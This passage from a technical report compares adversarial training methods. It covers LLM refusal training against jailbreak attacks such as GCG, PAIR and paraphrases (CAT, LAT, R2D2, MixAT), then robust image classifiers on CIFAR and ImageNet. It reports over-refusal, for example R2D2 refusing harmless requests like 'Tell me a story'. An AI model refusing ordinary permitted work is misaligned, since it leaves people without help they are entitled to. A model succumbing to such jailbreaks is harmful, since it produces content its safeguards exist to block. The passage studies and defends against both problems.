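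so it makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely. CAT's search pursues only the first of these goals. An untargeted version, which only tries to prevent the refusal, damaged the model's general abilities less but left it far more vulnerable to GCG. It was also much weaker against attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer for it.

Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to embedding-based training. The combination needs about nine times as many passes as plain refusal training, the same as embedding-based training alone. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate was 19.7% for the original model, 3.9% after plain refusal training and 0.9% with the combination. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 63.8%, 63.9% and 61.3%, respectively. The Llama 3 comparison doesn't include embedding-based training alone, so it doesn't show how much the hidden layers contributed.

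On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. Most of R2D2's passes are forward passes on candidate strings, which take less compute than backward passes and are easy to run in parallel. Comparing pass counts therefore overstates how much compute is saved by avoiding token search.

### Mixing paraphrases with embedding steps

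*MixAT* (2025) tests all three kinds of inner loop together and proposes a fourth. For half of the batches, its search begins by rewriting the request in ordinary language, using one of 40 strategies, and then takes gradient steps on the embeddings of the rewritten version. For the other half, it takes the steps from the plain request. The perturbation set is a ball around each paraphrase:

{ x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

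This overcomes the main limitation of a small radius. The paraphrase moves the input further than any small perturbation could, and the gradient steps search the area around the paraphrase.

The table shows results for Zephyr-7B on 40 harmful requests. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test for over-refusal. The two LAT rows differ in how training preserves ordinary behaviour.

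| Training search | GCG | PAIR | Paraphrases | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 97.5% | 87.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| Tokens (R2D2) | 0.0% | 7.5% | 65.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 5.0% | 42.5% | 40.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Activations (LAT, stays close to original outputs) | 45.0% | 85.0% | 62.5% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
| Activations (LAT, trains on conversations) | 20.0% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
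| Paraphrases only | 55.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 2.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

For each of the three older methods, at least one attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. R2D2 also refuses about two thirds of the harmless requests, and CAT refuses just under half of them. R2D2's refusals seem to depend on phrasing. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it refuses "Tell me a story", apparently because the harmful requests used in training are also commands. Common benchmarks can miss these refusals because they often leave out the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat.

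The LAT rows are weaker evidence against the method than they appear. No trained LAT version of Zephyr was available, so *MixAT* reports models trained with the public code, which proved hard to tune. The released LAT version of Llama 3 did better, with at least one attack succeeding on 40% of requests. But it answered only 63.6% of the XSTest requests, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues measured 99.8% compliance on their own set of harmless requests.

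These figures are also very noisy. Three runs of PAIR against the same CAT model succeeded on 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% of requests. For R2D2, *MixAT* reports a PAIR success rate of 7.5%, while Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in one place and 60% in another. Models from three MixAT training runs with different random seeds answered 88.4%, 74.0% and 62.8% of the harmless requests. The "any attack" figure for MixAT was 12.5% in all three runs, so MixAT's lead over the older methods is probably real.

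Varying the share of paraphrases gives the best evidence for combining the two kinds of search. With paraphrases in every batch and no embedding steps, at least one attack succeeded on 77.5% of requests. Adding embedding steps around each paraphrase cut this to 12.5%, and the model still answered 93.6% of the harmless requests. Alternating between paraphrases and embedding attacks on the plain request was worse than combining them in eight of the nine mixtures where *MixAT* compares the two. Most of these results come from single runs, but the gap is large.

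The search also has to be repeated as the model changes during training. Generating all the attacks in advance on the original model roughly doubled the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3.

A MixAT run on Zephyr-7B costs an estimated $11, compared with $8 for LAT, $20 for CAT and $192 for R2D2. MixAT is cheaper than CAT mainly because it makes 300 weight updates instead of 760, not because its search is faster. Using token search (100 GCG steps) on even a tenth of the examples raised the training time from about 2 hours to 16.

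MixAT stayed robust on larger models, but over-refusal got worse. On Qwen2.5-32B, at least one attack succeeded on 7.5% of requests, and the model went from answering 98.8% of harmless requests to answering 47.2%. All these experiments used open models released in 2023 and 2024, with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about how the same inner loops would affect today's largest models.

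## Comparisons under matched conditions

On RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, GradAlign has 43.93% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and Mądry and colleagues' PGD training has 44.04%. The GradAlign model is a PreActResNet-18 and the PGD model is a WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, so the similar scores don't show that the two inner loops are equally good.

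Other leaderboard entries show that network size and data can each make a difference of about eight points, while many of the inner-loop changes in earlier sections made a difference of one or two. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reports results for three networks trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. The PreActResNet-18 reached 58.50%, the WideResNet-28-10 63.38% and the WideResNet-70-16 66.10%. Gowal and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% without extra images and 65.87% with them.

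Training length, learning rate schedule, use of weight averaging and choice of reported checkpoint also differ between papers. Settings can affect results even within one research group. Jia and colleagues' two figures for a random start differ by about five points because they chose a better step size the second time.

### The FastAT Benchmark

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) tried to remove these differences. They reimplemented 19 fast training methods and two versions of PGD training in one codebase. Every method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. Training always runs for 100 epochs at ε = 8/255, with the same optimiser, learning-rate schedule and image augmentation, and without extra data.

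The benchmark attacks a set of held-out images with ten-step PGD (PGD-10) after each epoch and keeps the checkpoint that does best. Pan and Yao ran each method with three random seeds. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results and, for AutoAttack, the standard deviation across seeds.

| Method | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.17% | 42.99% | 37.28% ± 0.30 | 33 min |
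| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 49.15% | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 min |
| Free training | 75.20% | 49.32% | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 53.64% | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 53.57% | 47.99% ± 0.62 | 94 min |
| SSAT | 84.80% | 52.40% | 38.33% ± 1.55 | 35 min |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 50.74% | 32.46% ± 25.27 | 49 min |
| GAT | 85.10% | 54.91% | 49.15% ± 0.15 | 48 min |
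| Universal-perturbation start (FGSM-UAP) | 80.61% | 56.49% | 49.44% ± 0.14 | 43 min |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 56.43% | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 min |
| LIET | 80.68% | 56.69% | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 min |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 55.33% | 50.10% ± 0.18 | 49 min |
| PGD | 85.35% | 48.35% | 44.33% ± 0.08 | 116 min |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 55.05% | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 min |

NuAT penalises differences between the model's outputs on the clean and adversarial versions of a whole batch. LIET tries to prevent catastrophic overfitting by removing label information during training.

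PGD with averaging ranks first under AutoAttack, but the best single-step methods are within 0.6 points of it and take about 40% as long. This ranking leaves out clean accuracy. GAT is 0.7 points less robust than FGSM-PGI but 5.4 points more accurate on clean images, which many users would consider a good trade.

### Harder datasets change the order

| Method | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack | Tiny-ImageNet clean | Tiny-ImageNet AutoAttack |
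|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 39.50% | 16.62% | 39.99% | 14.87% |
| FGSM with a random start | 49.00% | 21.42% | 43.91% | 16.33% |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 47.50% | 18.79% |
| GradAlign | 54.61% | 25.37% | 45.43% | 17.87% |
| SSAT | 66.79% | 18.83% | 59.82% | 11.94% |
| GAT | 65.52% | 22.06% | 57.33% | 11.33% |
| FGSM-UAP | 57.84% | 25.84% | 49.39% | 18.90% |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 47.89% | 19.55% |
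| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 44.80% | 19.88% |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 26.63% | 10.20% |
| PGD | 59.11% | 21.44% | 51.37% | 17.04% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 57.62% | 26.90% | 48.07% | 19.77% |

Pan and Yao's claim that the rankings are broadly the same across datasets holds for LIET, FGSM-PGI and averaged PGD, which stay near the top, but not for NuAT or GAT. NuAT, the most robust fast method on CIFAR-10, comes last on CIFAR-100 and second to last on Tiny-ImageNet, and GAT falls well behind N-FGSM on both.

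NuAT's fall is probably due to its settings. Pan's method, which includes the same kind of penalty, reached only 11.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the penalty weight that worked on CIFAR-10, but about 26% with a quarter of that weight. A benchmark with fixed settings therefore measures both how good a method is and how well its settings transfer. *SORA* argues that this is the right test, because a fast method that needs a settings search on every dataset isn't really fast. Someone who plans to train many models on one dataset may reasonably disagree.

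The benchmark also covers only one radius. Lin compared N-FGSM with ten-step PGD at four radii on CIFAR-100. N-FGSM was within 1.1 percentage points of PGD at the three smaller radii (22.68% against 23.78% at the smallest), but at the largest, N-FGSM scored 0.00% and PGD scored 4.13%.

In Lin's own experiments, a penalty on abnormal adversarial examples prevented that collapse and slightly improved N-FGSM at every radius. In the benchmark, however, N-FGSM with this penalty scores 22.74% on CIFAR-100, two points lower than N-FGSM alone.

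### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network, which follows the first slowly:

w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

Here w denotes the current weights, and w̄ is the average that Pan and Yao test. With these numbers, the average covers roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

Averaging takes almost no computation and leaves the search unchanged, yet the averaged PGD model is more robust than the unaveraged one by 6.2 points on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, this gain is larger than the spread from N-FGSM to NuAT.

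Some of the gain might come from label smoothing. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging and label smoothing to every method, but the unaveraged PGD model must be an exception, and they don't say whether it used label smoothing.

The fast methods all use averaging, so averaged PGD is the fair reference. Fifteen of the 19 fast methods beat unaveraged PGD on CIFAR-10 (one by 0.01 points), but none beats averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, only LIET beats averaged PGD, by 0.11 points, which is well within the variation between seeds. Pan and Yao write that single-step methods can "match or surpass" PGD training, but the support for "surpass" comes mostly from comparisons with the unaveraged model.

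Weight averaging also hides catastrophic overfitting. Pan examined the benchmark's training curves and found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in which the current weights had collapsed. In seven of them, the averaged weights never collapsed, and in the other four they collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later. The benchmark can then select a checkpoint from before the average collapses. Averaging gave less protection on CIFAR-100, where the averaged weights also eventually collapsed in all nine collapsed runs that Pan could identify.

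The benchmark checks the model with PGD after every epoch and scores the best one, which explains how plain FGSM can score 37.28% when Andriushchenko and Flammarion's FGSM model ended with no robustness. When Pan repeated the benchmark's FGSM training, the weights collapsed at epochs 19 to 21 with all three seeds. The selected model therefore probably comes from early in training, which would also explain why its clean accuracy is the lowest of all the methods. The benchmark's scores don't measure how safely a method runs without those checks.

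### Separating the search from the penalties

Many of the leading methods, including FGSM-PGI, GAT, NuAT, GradAlign and ELLE, also add a penalty to the training loss. In the benchmark, FGSM-PGI is 6.8 points more robust than a random start, but this difference can't be attributed to its carried-over start alone. In Jia and colleagues' own experiments, most of the gain came from the penalty.

N-FGSM has no such penalty, so comparing it with averaged PGD better shows what a longer search adds. PGD is ahead by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.0 on Tiny-ImageNet, but takes about 3.5 times as long to train. The comparison is still imperfect because N-FGSM trains on images outside the perturbation set.

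The benchmark doesn't include multi-step PGD with the penalties that the fast methods use. With those penalties, the longer search might well regain a larger lead. In Sriramanan and colleagues' experiments, where both methods penalised output changes, ten-step TRADES beat single-step GAT on both networks.

Pan's later method, which adds weight resets to a penalised single-step search, beats averaged PGD on two datasets, scoring 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. It takes about half as long as PGD on CIFAR-10. The resets never activated on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so those gains come from the rest of the method. Pan also adjusted its penalty weights for each dataset and compared it with the benchmark's existing scores, without retuning the other methods. The 0.70-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet is more convincing than the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100, which is small for a comparison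 like this.

Pan and Yao, who worked on the benchmark, helped to design LIET, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP, which together take four of the top seven places on CIFAR-10. Pan is also the first author of CR, one of the attacks used for testing. Nothing suggests that they deliberately favoured their own methods. Averaged PGD comes first on two of the three datasets, FGSM-PGI and NuAT do as well as their methods on CIFAR-10, and the code is public. But researchers know how to get good results from their own methods, and Pan and Yao had to reimplement everyone else's, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

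### The test attack changes the ranking

Under a 50-step PGD attack, seven fast training methods beat averaged PGD training on CIFAR-10. LIET leads with 55.97% robust accuracy, compared with 54.17% for averaged PGD. Under AutoAttack, LIET falls by 6.0 points and averaged PGD by 3.7, so averaged PGD ranks first. SSAT shifts even more, from 4 points ahead of unaveraged PGD under PGD-10 to 6 points behind it under AutoAttack.

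ELLE is the most extreme case, with 50.74% under PGD-10 and 32.46% under AutoAttack. The standard deviation of 25 points suggests that one of its three runs failed. The table gives estimates of each run's accuracy, calculated from the published mean and standard deviation on the assumption that the other two runs had equal accuracy.

| Attack | Two healthy runs | Failed run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 53% | 47% |
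| PGD, 20 steps | 52% | 42% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 52% | 37% |
| CR | 47% | 25% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

Assuming two equal runs is a guess, but it gives the healthy runs almost the same accuracy under CR as under AutoAttack, which is also true of other healthy models in the benchmark. If the guess is right, the failed model had almost no real robustness but would still have looked respectable in a paper that tested only with PGD-10.

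The benchmark uses PGD-10 to choose checkpoints, so it can select a model that does well against PGD-10 but poorly against stronger attacks. In Pan's own experiments, one collapsed checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy against PGD-10 on held-out images but about 7.5% against AutoAttack. Choosing checkpoints with a stronger attack would take more time but avoid some of these mistakes.

Some older results also change under AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues' MMA model with the largest cap had 47.18% accuracy at 8/255 in their own tests. RobustBench lists an MMA model with the same clean accuracy (84.36%) at 41.44%. The TRADES model in their comparison hardly changed, from 52.92% to 53.08%, so the signs of gradient masking in the MMA models were probably real. Sensible adversarial training, which did badly against RayS in Chen and Gu's study, has a robust accuracy of only 34.22% on RobustBench.

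Pan also checked whether healthy models resist attacks on the same images. He ranked the images by how well they withstood AutoAttack and compared the rankings from 16 models using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.82, compared with 0.39 for a collapsed model. But ranking the images only by how hard they are to classify without an attack gives 0.79, so most of the agreement comes from the images rather than the training.

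### What leads RobustBench

In April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The CIFAR-100 leader was a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, with 42.66% robust accuracy. The top of the leaderboard changed little. When Bunzel analysed the leaderboard in July for *VanillaBench* (2026), the newest of its 98 CIFAR-10 models for this radius dated from 2024.

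RobustBench lists each model's network and extra data, the factors that have driven its record results, but not its inner loop. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) likewise attributes recent progress to more data on CIFAR-10 and larger models on ImageNet. Among entries whose search this report has already described, the highest is Gowal and colleagues' model in 13th place, from a study that used ten-step searches by default. The single-step entries are much lower, at 51.12% for backward smoothing and 43.21% for FGSM with a random start, but they date from 2020 and used no extra data, so their rank is poor evidence about the effect of the search.

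The leaderboard has another example of how the test attack can change a ranking. MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained model's internal features by adding an operation to the model, and it doesn't change the inner loop. The table compares three models with and without it.

| Base model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
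| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse appears to add one to two points when models are tested with AutoAttack. The stronger attack replaces the gradient of the added operation with a smoother approximation, and against it all three models do worse than they did without MeanSparse. Bunzel uses only AutoAttack and therefore names a MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench uses the strongest known attack and ranks the same model second. The leaderboard's organisers anticipated this problem, and their paper *RobustBench* invites outside researchers to submit attacks designed for particular defences.

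### ImageNet

Robust ImageNet models train with fewer PGD steps than the ten common on CIFAR-10. The survey by Zhao and colleagues lists a Swin-L model trained with three steps, which reaches 59.6% robust accuracy, and a ViT-g/14, a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, trained with two or three steps, which reaches 71.0%. The usual radius on ImageNet is 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 radius, and the loss is probably closer to linear over that distance. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain FGSM training avoided catastrophic overfitting at this radius.

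Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, kept the inner loop at two steps of APGD and raised accuracy against AutoAttack by almost 12 points through other changes to training. They used a ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, with extra convolutions at the input. It reached 37.6% when trained from random weights for 50 epochs. Starting from an ordinary trained model raised this to 42.2%, adding stronger image augmentation raised it to 47.5%, and extending training to 300 epochs raised it to 49.5%.

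The number of steps can be misleading in comparisons across papers. Singh and colleagues' basic ConvNeXt-T, without the extra convolutions, had 37.1% after two-step training. The survey lists another ConvNeXt-T with 44.4% after single-step training. That model trained for 110 epochs instead of 50, and its training recipe evidently mattered more than using one fewer step.

Singh and colleagues also found that weight averaging had little or no effect on robustness, whereas it added six points on CIFAR-10. They used a different decay rate and much stronger augmentation, so dataset size may not explain the difference. Changes to the search alone have had modest effects on ImageNet so far. Huang and colleagues gained one point at 2/255 by replacing ATTA's fixed step with ATAS's adaptive one.
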